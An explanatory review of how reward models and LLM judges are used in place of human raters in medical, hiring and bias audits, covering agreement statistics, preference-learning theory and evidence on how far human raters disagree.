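# Learned reward models as stand-ins for human raters in high-stakes audits

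## What does it mean to let a scorer stand in for human raters?

An audit of an AI system systematically checks whether the system's outputs or decisions are good enough, or whether they treat groups of people differently. Much of this requires judgment, such as deciding whether a piece of medical advice was safe or whether the summary of a job interview was fair to the candidate. Human raters (clinicians, recruiters, crowd workers) have usually made those judgments, but their time is scarce and expensive. Auditors therefore increasingly use a scorer, meaning any automated system that gives ratings in place of a human rater.

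Suppose a health service wants to audit a chatbot that advises patients on whether to go to hospital. The service has collected 1,000 replies. A clinician who spends three minutes on each would need 50 hours, and because clinicians can disagree, the service would want at least two to rate each reply. Instead, it asks clinicians to rate a sample and uses a scorer to mark all 1,000 replies as acceptable or unacceptable. It then reports the share that passed. The service can rely on that figure only if clinicians would have passed roughly the same replies.

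Real audits resemble this one. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 replies from OpenAI's consumer health tool to 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The prompt made the tool choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), so the study needed no scorer. In 33 of 64 replies to clear emergencies, the tool chose a less urgent option than D.

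Patients do not normally ask for a letter, though. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six other models in several formats. When the models answered in prose, two of the six also served as graders and converted all the answers into letters. On the four emergency cases, the under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt, 50% with patient-style messages and prose answers, and 21% with the same messages and a forced letter. Every prose answer counted as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders classified as C, "within 24–48 hours". Each format drew fresh replies, so the study cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the grading. But the two graders disagreed on 11.5% of the prose replies, so the grading could have had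 a large effect on the results.

### What the scorer is doing in the audit

In the hospital example, the scorer grades quality. An auditor could also use the same 1,000 replies to check for bias. The auditor would vary the patient's name or dialect, then either compare the scorer's marks across groups or have the scorer judge whether a reply is prejudiced. Sometimes the scorer itself is audited, because its marks decide what happens to people. ETS, the American testing organisation, uses an essay-scoring engine called e-rater alongside human ratings in the GRE and TOEFL, tests used in university admissions. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) explained that e-rater's mark counted towards the TOEFL essay score, but was used only to confirm the human mark in the GRE.

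People often confuse these roles, but evidence that a model suits one does not show that it suits another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared models' scores on RewardBench, a standard quality test for reward models, with their behaviour on social questions. Across 24 models, those with higher benchmark scores tended to be more accurate on safety and moral judgment (a rank correlation of 0.80) but worse at avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). A scorer that grades well can therefore still be a poor choice for finding bias or ranking applicants.

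### Reward models, LLM judges and older engines

A reward model is trained on human ratings or preferences to predict, as a single number, how good people would find a text. In the usual design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, developers add a small output layer to a language model and fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers. The comparisons used for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, covered about 33,000 prompts. Only differences between the numbers are meaningful. Someone must set a threshold before a reward of 2.3 can count as a pass or a fail, and in the hospital audit that would require clinicians' ratings.

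An LLM judge is a general language model prompted, often with a rubric, to grade or compare outputs. *RightDiff* (2026), which compares several families of scorer, distinguishes judges by their lack of task-specific training. Human feedback shaped the underlying model, but a judge can grade clinical replies without anyone first collecting ratings from clinicians. Those ratings, if anyone collects them, serve as a later check on the judge's scores.

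Older scoring engines such as e-rater compute measurable features of a text (grammar, spelling, organisation) and combine them to predict the grades human readers gave earlier essays. They went into high-stakes use in 1999, with the GMAT business-school test. Zhang warned that because such engines learn their criteria from graded essays, they can inherit the graders' biases.

The line between reward models and LLM judges has blurred. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes reward models that output only a number from "generative" ones, which use a language model to write out the preference, and some teams fine-tune LLM judges on expert ratings. Still, most of the recent evidence concerns LLM judges that are prompted without fine-tuning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges: 7 from 2024, 81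 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Of these, 132 used prompting and 10 used fine-tuning. The review searched only for LLM judges, so its counts cannot show how rare reward models are in health audits. They do show where researchers have put their effort, and an auditor can learn little from results for a prompted judge about a reward model trained on crowd workers' preferences.

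### Measuring agreement

Say that a clinician rates all 1,000 replies after all, and that the clinician and the scorer each pass 900 of them. Their marks might line up like this:

| | Scorer passes | Scorer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician passes | 825 | 75 | 900 |
| Clinician fails | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of replies that get the same mark from both, here 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. Much of that would happen anyway. Two raters who each passed 90% of replies at random would both pass 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), which already makes 82%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

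$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Had the clinician and the scorer each passed half the replies, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% would have given a kappa of 0.70.

The table also gives two rates that an auditor can act on. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable replies that the scorer passes, here 825 of 900, or 92%. Specificity is the share of truly unacceptable replies that it fails, here 25 of 100, so three out of four bad replies get through. A program that passed every reply would catch no bad ones, yet it would agree with the clinician 90% of the time, five percentage points more than this scorer.

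F1 is calculated separately for each label. If TP is the number of correct uses of the label, FP the number of false uses and FN the number of misses, then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). In the example, F1 is 0.92 for "pass" and 0.25 for "fail", and their plain average, called macro-F1, is 0.58. Macro-F1 is popular in medical benchmarks that grade by rubric criterion, a single written requirement that a reply either meets or does not meet, as many of them do. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adopted it because met criteria were rarer than unmet ones, and *LiveMedBench* (2026) did so because plain accuracy misleads when one label dominates. Both also computed macro-F1 between physicians, for comparison with the LLM grader's figure.

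*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because it collapses when one label dominates, even if the raters hardly ever disagree. It gives PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead, which would be 0.70 and 0.82 for the table above. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) keeps kappa but reports raw agreement next to it for the same reason. The objection is fair, and kappa is also unstable when there are only a few failures. But in a safety audit the rare label is the dangerous reply, so for a scorer that misses three in four of those replies, the kappa of 0.17 seems a much better summary than the AC1 of 0.82, though publishing the whole table is better still.

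How much raw agreement overstates a scorer's reliability depends on the data. Li and colleagues cite an LLM judge of clinical dialogues and discharge summaries with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report a larger drop for 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, with agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. Chance correction explains only part of that drop, because their raw figure also leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie. If the three labels were equally common, correcting 85% for chance would give a kappa of about 0.78.

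Many audits use a scale instead of pass and fail, and their usual measure is correlation, which shows whether the scorer puts replies in the same order as the clinician but ignores the level of the scores. If a clinician gives four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the scorer gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the two never agree. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. Its "absolute agreement" form counts a constant shift as error and gives about 0.77 for these four replies. Its "consistency" form ignores the shift, so an auditor should check which form a study used. Weighted kappa is a similar measure for ordered categories, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it to check an LLM judge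 and compares the result with the same statistic computed between human experts.

A scorer can get a high value on any of these measures and still make the errors that matter most. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots' triage advice with reference levels. The chatbots' weighted kappas ran from 0.84 to 0.92, which most readers would call excellent, yet they under-triaged between 8% and 22% of the high-risk cases. The chatbots were being tested, not used as scorers, but weighted kappa is calculated the same way in both cases.

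### Reliability, validity and differences between groups

A scorer is reliable if it gives consistent scores and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. Random error tends to cancel out over 1,000 replies, but scoring more replies does not reduce systematic error.

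An LLM judge can be almost perfectly reliable and still badly invalid. Norman and colleagues ran the small model Qwen 3 8B repeatedly on the same comparisons and got nearly identical verdicts (a test-retest reliability of 0.992). But when they showed each pair in both orders, the rate at which it chose the first answer was 19 percentage points away from 50%. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested validity more directly by making small edits to texts, some of which changed the quality being judged and others only the register. Seven LLM judges averaged 0.945 for holding steady when only the register changed, but 0.319 for responding when the quality changed. The same study found that a simple model given only surface form could reproduce 67% of MT-Bench's human votes. Some of a scorer's agreement with people may therefore come from features that neither should reward.

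Agreement with human raters is evidence of a scorer's validity only to the extent that the human ratings are valid, as Zhang noted about essay engines and Chehbouni and colleagues note about LLM judges. Fraile Navarro and colleagues encountered this problem when a physician re-examined 15 disputed replies. The physician agreed with at least one of the two LLM judges every time about what the reply literally recommended. But the physician's own answer about what the patient ought to have done fell within the benchmark's accepted range only 6 times out of 15. The judges had therefore mostly understood the replies, and the dispute was over the clinical standard. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, so the proportions will not generalise.

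A scorer that gives the right overall average can still mislead an audit of group differences, because errors that cancel in the average may not cancel within each group. For example, the 1,000 replies in the table could be split evenly between patients who write in a dialect and patients who write standard English, with the clinician passing 450 of the 500 replies in each group. If the scorer wrongly fails 60 good replies and wrongly passes 30 bad ones in the dialect group, and the numbers are 15 and 45 in the other group, the totals match the table and the overall pass rate is still the correct 90%. But the scorer passes 84% of the dialect group and 96% of the other, so differential error has created a 12-point gap where none exists. Equal error rates can also distort the comparison, by shrinking real gaps. With a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 25% in both groups, any real gap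 shrinks to a sixth of its size, so a six-point gap appears as one point.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a real case of differential error, between conditions rather than groups of people. Teams of three AI agents planned a trip, and Rodrigues planted an error in each agent's briefing, such as the wrong destination in the booking agent's briefing. When every agent saw its teammates' messages, the hallucination rate measured by an LLM judge rose from 0.289 to 0.554. The agents were mostly quoting the wrong destination as a teammate's claim, and the judge counted each mention as a false statement. Rodrigues had read the increase as false beliefs spreading. Once three other LLM judges separated assertions from quotations, the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Human labels to confirm the re-scoring are still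 pending.

Even with a perfect scorer, an audit may have too few bad replies to measure a difference between groups. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who could read the answers directly as letters, found under-triage in 17.0% of replies to Black patients and 14.3% of replies to white patients. With so few cases of under-triage, the data were compatible with anything from 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. A scorer's own errors add to that uncertainty. For essay engines, Zhang advised checking whether human–machine agreement holds across population groups. In the hospital audit, that requires enough clinician ratings within each group, including enough ratings of bad replies, to estimate the scorer's errors there.

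## What does a scorer learn from human ratings, and what does it lose?

Suppose the health service trains its own reward model. It shows clinicians thousands of patient messages, each with two possible replies, and asks which reply is better. Training has to turn those choices into a function r that gives any single reply a number.

### From choices to one number

Most reward models do this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two replies' numbers:

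$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Raters are equally likely to choose either reply when the scores are equal, and they choose A 88% of the time when its score is 2 points higher. Developers adjust the model to minimise the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all the comparisons. The penalty is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the rater's choice.

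Now say that 100 clinicians compare the same two replies to a patient with chest pain. Seventy mildly prefer A because it is clearer. The other thirty think A is dangerous because it tells the patient to wait until morning. If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), the loss for this pair is

$$-70\log\sigma(d) - 30\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),$$

which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, so d = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. The model learns that A is the better reply. It would learn exactly the same gap if the seventy thought B was dangerous and the thirty mildly preferred it, or if all 100 clinicians found the replies nearly equal and each had a 70% chance of picking A. Comparisons record which reply won, without the strength of feeling or the reason. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out, Bradley-Terry can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

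Many developers discard even the split by taking a majority vote before training, which leaves one label in favour of A. On that label alone, the loss keeps falling as the gap in scores grows, so only regularisation (a penalty on extreme values) and evidence from other pairs limit the gap.

### Ratings on a scale

The health service could instead ask clinicians to rate each reply from 1 to 5 and train the model to minimise its squared error. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, so this method, regression, does respond to strength of feeling. The same 100 clinicians might give these ratings:

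| | 70 clinicians | 30 clinicians | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 4 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Reply B | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |

Regression scores B slightly higher than A, whereas Bradley-Terry ranked A first. If the seventy had instead held the stronger preference, giving A a 4 and B a 1, while the thirty gave A a 3 and B a 4, the means would be 3.7 for A and 1.9 for B. But regression depends on clinicians using the scale in roughly the same way, and it still gives each reply a single score. With a pass mark of 3, reply A passes with its original score of 3.1, and a reader can't tell from that score that thirty clinicians gave it the lowest mark available.

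Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ran the first comparison of the two methods on matched data by adding preferences to a dataset that already had ratings. Their best reward model combined both. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison across a pool of base models and found that regression performed much better. One possible reason is that the preference version leaves out pairs that raters could not tell apart, since a binary choice cannot record a tie. Benchmark scores like these mostly measure whether a model picks the reply that people preferred, so they are weak evidence of how either method treats the thirty.

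### An unannounced vote

A real training set contains many replies, and the score for A depends on all of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effect of differences between raters that the model cannot observe, which they call hidden context. They proved that Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

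How much the minority's objection counts depends on which other replies are in the training set. If we add two mediocre replies, C and D, to the chest-pain example, the seventy rank the four replies A, B, C, D. The thirty still think A is dangerous and rank them B, C, D, A. Reply A beats each alternative 70% of the time, so its average is 70%. Reply B beats A only 30% of the time but always beats C and D, so its average is 77%. The model now scores B above A, though no clinician has changed their mind about either. An auditor who downloads a ready-made reward model will rarely know which replies were in its training set.

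A scorer can also serve minorities badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out because the users who are slightly annoyed by it outnumber those who would benefit greatly. Averaging the benefits across users would have kept it in. They also warn that a rule giving extra weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

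None of this matters if the disagreement is random noise of the same shape for every reply, because the learned order then matches the order of the means. Such uniform noise seems unlikely in a clinical audit, where raters presumably disagree more about risky replies than about routine ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can, in general, identify the mean from comparisons alone, however many a developer collects.

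Borda voting also rewards raters who misstate their preferences. The seventy could put A back on top by pretending to prefer C and D to B. Crowd workers have little reason to do this, but a vendor's staff might if their ratings trained the scorer that would audit the vendor's product.

Hidden context can come from the instructions as well as from the raters. In one widely used dataset, raters were asked to pick the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the combined model 25%. An auditor who pools ratings of "helpful" and "safe" into one score can expect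 a similar compromise.

### Whose opinions end up in the score?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions trained reward models match. Seven open models scored every possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores for each question into shares that add up to 1 and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. As a further check, Elle used a second dataset, which contained people's feedback on conversations with chatbots.

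How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On the conversation data, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

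Elle then tried to steer the models by adding a description of the target group to the prompt, in three styles. The effect sizes were 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15, and most models matched the group better without the description. An auditor therefore cannot expect a reward model to score like older patients, for example, just because the prompt describes them.

The ranking of groups is more informative than the absolute figures, which partly depend on how evenly a model spreads its scores across the answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were trained to score chatbot replies, so survey answers are unusual inputs for them. The study shows that reward models have leanings, but it doesn't show how those leanings affect scores for clinical advice.

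Reward models can also inherit such leanings from the pretrained models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement and autonomy, such as "freedom". The difference appeared even between models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data.

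When Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of models, the gap narrowed early and then stopped closing. Gemma and Llama came together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The study tested one-word answers, which are very different from triage advice, but an audit with only a few thousand clinician comparisons should assume that some of its scorer's preferences will come from the base model.

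### Keeping the disagreement

A scorer that returns one number is also poor at flagging replies that people would dispute. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two datasets with several raters per pair. A regression model scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite replies. The team also tested whether a small gap identifies disputed pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen undisputed one (0.5 is chance). The single-number models they trained got 0.44 to 0.49, even when the training data included every rater's vote.

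One remedy is to predict a distribution of ratings. When Zhang and colleagues had the model output a mean and a variance, AUROC rose to 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, with no loss of accuracy in predicting people's choices. When the model instead predicted the share of raters who would give each mark from 1 to 5, AUROC reached 0.65, but accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The improvement is modest. At 0.65, the model still rates a disputed pair as less disputed than an undisputed one about a third of the time. That might be good enough for deciding which replies to send to a second clinician, but not for doing without one. The method also needs several ratings per reply and access to the individual votes, which the original releases of both datasets had merged.

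With a predicted distribution of scores, the auditor can judge a reply by the low end, so that the thirty clinicians' objection counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this in their jailbreak test, using the lowest 1% of the distribution instead of the mean. Their best version reduced the share of harmful answers preferred from 32% to 13% without changing accuracy on helpfulness.

The predicted spread can be hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying a model's means and standard deviations by ten leaves its predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine how large the disagreement is. They add two coarse labels to each reply, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 2 and 4, and 84% of clinicians put a reply above the first and 50% above the second. The only bell curve that fits has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation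 of 2. Fang and colleagues generated these labels with other reward models and LLM judges because existing datasets lack them. An audit would need people to supply the labels, or the spread might not reflect human disagreement at all.

A bell curve may also have the wrong shape. Fitted to reply A's ratings in the table, it would peak near 3, a mark no clinician gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that real ratings often form separate clusters or split between low and high, and proposes a model that can predict such shapes. But not every split reflects a difference of opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters sometimes choose without an underlying preference. A model that predicts distributions would reproduce that noise as if it were a considered view.

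A scorer has to model individual raters to show who objects, because even a perfect distribution shows only how many people do. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this with a classifier of toxic comments, which is not a reward model in the usual sense but learns from human ratings in a similar way. It predicts how each rater in the dataset would rate a new comment, and the user chooses a jury of 12 by specifying its make-up. The average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given each rater's demographic groups but not their identity had an average error of 0.81, so much of the gain came from people's own past ratings.

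When 18 online moderators designed juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. This required a dataset of more than 107,000 comments and 17,280 raters, each of whom had rated at least 20 comments and answered questions about their background. Few audits could collect comparable data from clinicians.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive design for reward models, which learns a handful of shared scoring functions and gives each rater a set of weights on them. Training it still requires a record of who made each comparison. Someone also has to decide how to combine the raters' scores, and no voting rule has every desirable property. But an auditor can state and defend that decision openly, whereas in ordinary training it is made by default.

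### Where an LLM judge gets its preferences

A prompted LLM judge needs none of the audit's own ratings, but the prompt only steers a model that already has biases from its training. The model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it to follow instructions and please people, often with reward models like those above.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 LLM judges with 971 human raters on how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. When the prompt contained no demographic information, every instruction-tuned judge was closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones, and closer to college-educated raters than to less-educated ones. Elle's reward models showed the opposite pattern for education. The tasks and models differed too much for the two results to conflict, but an auditor cannot assume that all scorers are closest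 to the same groups by default.

Telling instruction-tuned judges to answer as a Black rater moved their marks further from those of actual Black raters, especially on offensiveness. Black raters found the texts more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the judges' marks by 0.080. Women's marks hardly differed from the average, but the judges raised their marks by 0.039 when told to answer as a woman. Before instruction tuning, the same kinds of prompt had helped on average for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that the tuning replaced each group's perspective with a stereotype of it.

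LLM judges also tend to pick a winner when human raters disagree. In one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, a judge picked a winner in 76% of the pairs that strongly divided the raters, slightly more than the 73% of pairs on which the raters agreed. When raters disagreed over whether to answer a request or refuse it, the judge chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

A rubric that lists criteria gives the auditor only some control, because it usually leaves the judge to decide how much each criterion counts. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of replies, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on about 86% of the attribute comparisons. Much of their disagreement came from how they weighted the attributes.

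Cao and colleagues therefore kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from reference labels, most of them based on human or AI preferences. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66% to 72%. In a test of four judges with only 256 labels per dataset, this method worked better than fine-tuning. A hospital could plausibly collect that many labels from its clinicians, but if each label is a majority verdict, the labels again omit the views of the thirty dissenters. Reweighting also cannot correct a judge that gets an attribute wrong, and when judges chose different winners, they agreed on which reply was more factually accurate only 64% of the time.

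## How far do human raters agree with one another?

The more often raters split, the more a majority label leaves out. In medicine, the most evidence on this comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots. Physicians read a conversation and a chatbot's reply, then marked whether the reply met one rubric criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

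Kappa is only about 0.38, despite fairly good raw agreement, because the physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and so would often agree by chance.

### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas found that only 2.4% of the variance in the marks came from some physicians being stricter than others across the board. Dropping the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a hospital would gain little by removing harsh or lenient raters.

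Another 15.8% came from differences between criteria, because some are easier to meet than others. But physicians don't necessarily disagree about a criterion that most replies fail, and differences between criteria explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

The remaining 81.8% is unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret it as noise, because physicians react differently to particular cases and the same physician might give a different mark on another day. But their model has no term for the individual case, so the unexplained part must also include real differences between replies that every physician would recognise. The published figures give a rough estimate of each share. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement then accounts for about 60% of the variance in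 the marks, and differences between replies that physicians agree about account for nearly a quarter.

Very little predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. No two medical specialties differed reliably in their disagreement rates. A model given features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.58, and models given a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. An auditor who can afford a second clinician for only some of the replies would therefore struggle to tell from the text which replies physicians would disagree on.

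The clearest clue to why raters disagree is missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate panel of physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty, if any, the conversation contained. The physician raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the uncertainty was reducible, meaning the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty.

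This makes sense if physicians fill in missing information with different assumptions. A patient who writes "my chest hurts" without giving an age could be 20 or 70, and the same reply could be fine for one and dangerous for the other. When the science is unsettled, two physicians can easily agree that a good reply should admit it. But the comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying, which may explain some of the difference. The type of uncertainty also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The hospital should still give its raters the patient's age and history where it has them, but most of the disagreement would probably remain.

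### Triage and job interviews

Nurses who sort emergency patients by urgency seem to agree more closely. Many use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 nurses in four Swiss hospitals rated 30 written cases, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but works with any number of raters. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports a weighted kappa of 0.70 between a nurse's triage and an expert physician's.

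Nissen, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2013) studied real patients and a different five-level scale in *Inter-rater agreement of the triagesystem RETTS-HEV*. Two nurses in a Danish emergency department assessed each of 146 patients at the same time, without seeing each other's ratings, and the kappa was 0.60. Written cases may inflate agreement because every nurse gets the same facts in the same words, whereas two nurses at a bedside can notice different things.

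These figures are all higher than the 0.38 for HealthBench, perhaps because triage scales come with explicit rules that nurses apply every day. The comparison is rough, though, because the mix of cases also affects all these measures. Agreement also doesn't show that the nurses were right. Studies of the Emergency Severity Index commonly check it against deaths soon afterwards and admissions to intensive care (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*). An audit of a chatbot's written advice rarely has outcomes like these to check against.

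In hiring, agreement depends heavily on whether the raters saw the same interview. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) pooled 125 reliability estimates covering 32,428 people. The average was 0.74 when interviewers sat on the same panel but 0.44 when each held a separate interview. Panel members hear the same answers on the same day, while separate interviews add variation in what the candidate says and in how the candidate and the interviewer feel.

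An auditor therefore has to match the human benchmark to the scorer's task. If the scorer and a recruiter both read the same transcript, the panel figure is the fairer comparison. If the recruiter held a second interview instead, the lower figure applies, for reasons unrelated to the scorer's quality.

In the second situation, a scorer could achieve a correlation higher than 0.44. Suppose that interviewers' errors are random and independent, and that a scorer exactly reproduces the average rating a candidate would get from a very large number of interviewers. Its correlation with any single interviewer would be √0.44, or about 0.66. A scorer that correlates 0.44 with an interviewer agrees with that interviewer as well as a second interviewer would, but is still well below this maximum.

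### Who sees bias in a medical answer?

Raters agree far less about whether an answer is biased. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) introduced EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 medical questions designed to draw out biased answers. They put questions to Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, and recruited 11 physicians, 9 health-equity experts and 262 members of the public to rate the answers. All three groups rated the same 240 answers, including 100 to deliberately provocative questions. At least three people from each group were meant to rate every answer.

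| | Physicians | Health-equity experts | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings that reported bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| Answers that a majority of the group called biased | 1.7% | 8.0% | 21% |
| Krippendorff's alpha (bias or no bias) | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

An audit that used the public's majority label would report about twelve times as much bias as one that used the physicians'. Taking a majority also reduced the amount of bias reported by every group of raters, most of all by the physicians.

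The alphas are close to zero. When one physician called an answer biased, another physician did so about 16% of the time, compared with 8% for answers in general. For the public, the figures were 44% and 43%, so knowing that one person had flagged an answer barely helped predict whether another would. Reports of bias among the public also varied widely by age, from 68% of ratings by people aged 18 to 24 to 22% of ratings by people aged 65 or over.

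The gap between physicians and equity experts varies. Across EquityMedQA as a whole, the two groups reported bias at similar rates, 14.1% and 12.6%. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the public may have drawn on a wider range of experience, or may have flagged answers out of caution when they lacked the expertise to judge. The researchers had no independent standard for deciding which group was right.

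### Separating noise from opinion

Low agreement can mean that raters hold different views or that they are careless and inconsistent. An auditor should average out inconsistency but may want to preserve a difference of view. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to tell the two apart, using cases that the same person rated twice.

They assume that each rater has a primary label for each case, the one that the rater would give most often if asked again and again. Let p be the chance that a rater gives the other label on a particular occasion. A rater contradicts themselves when exactly one of two ratings departs from the primary label, so the rate of self-contradiction r is

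$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

If a share s of the raters chose a label, the share for whom it is the primary label is then

$$s^* = \frac{s-p}{1-2p}.$$

Gordon and colleagues corrected for raters' inconsistency in 1.8 million online comments labeled toxic or not. For comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeats, so p, the chance that a label differs from the rater's own usual view, is about 0.18. Correcting for this turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, which still leaves about a third of raters holding the opposite view.

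The team then considered a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label. Its AUROC is 1 against majority labels by definition, but 0.70 against the individual votes and 0.73 against the estimated primary labels. Most of the drop therefore comes from settled differences of opinion, and a small part comes from noise. A real toxicity classifier (an ordinary trained model, not a reward model or an LLM judge) fell from 0.97 against majority labels to 0.73 against primary labels.

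The perfect classifier's recall was 0.49, meaning that about half of all the settled "toxic" opinions were about comments the majority considered acceptable. By contrast, on a task of identifying which sense of a word a sentence used, a perfect classifier agreed with 99.7% of primary labels.

The method probably doesn't remove all the noise. When Gordon and colleagues tested it on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, it closed only about a quarter of the gap between accuracy measured on single ratings and accuracy measured on each rater's most common answer.

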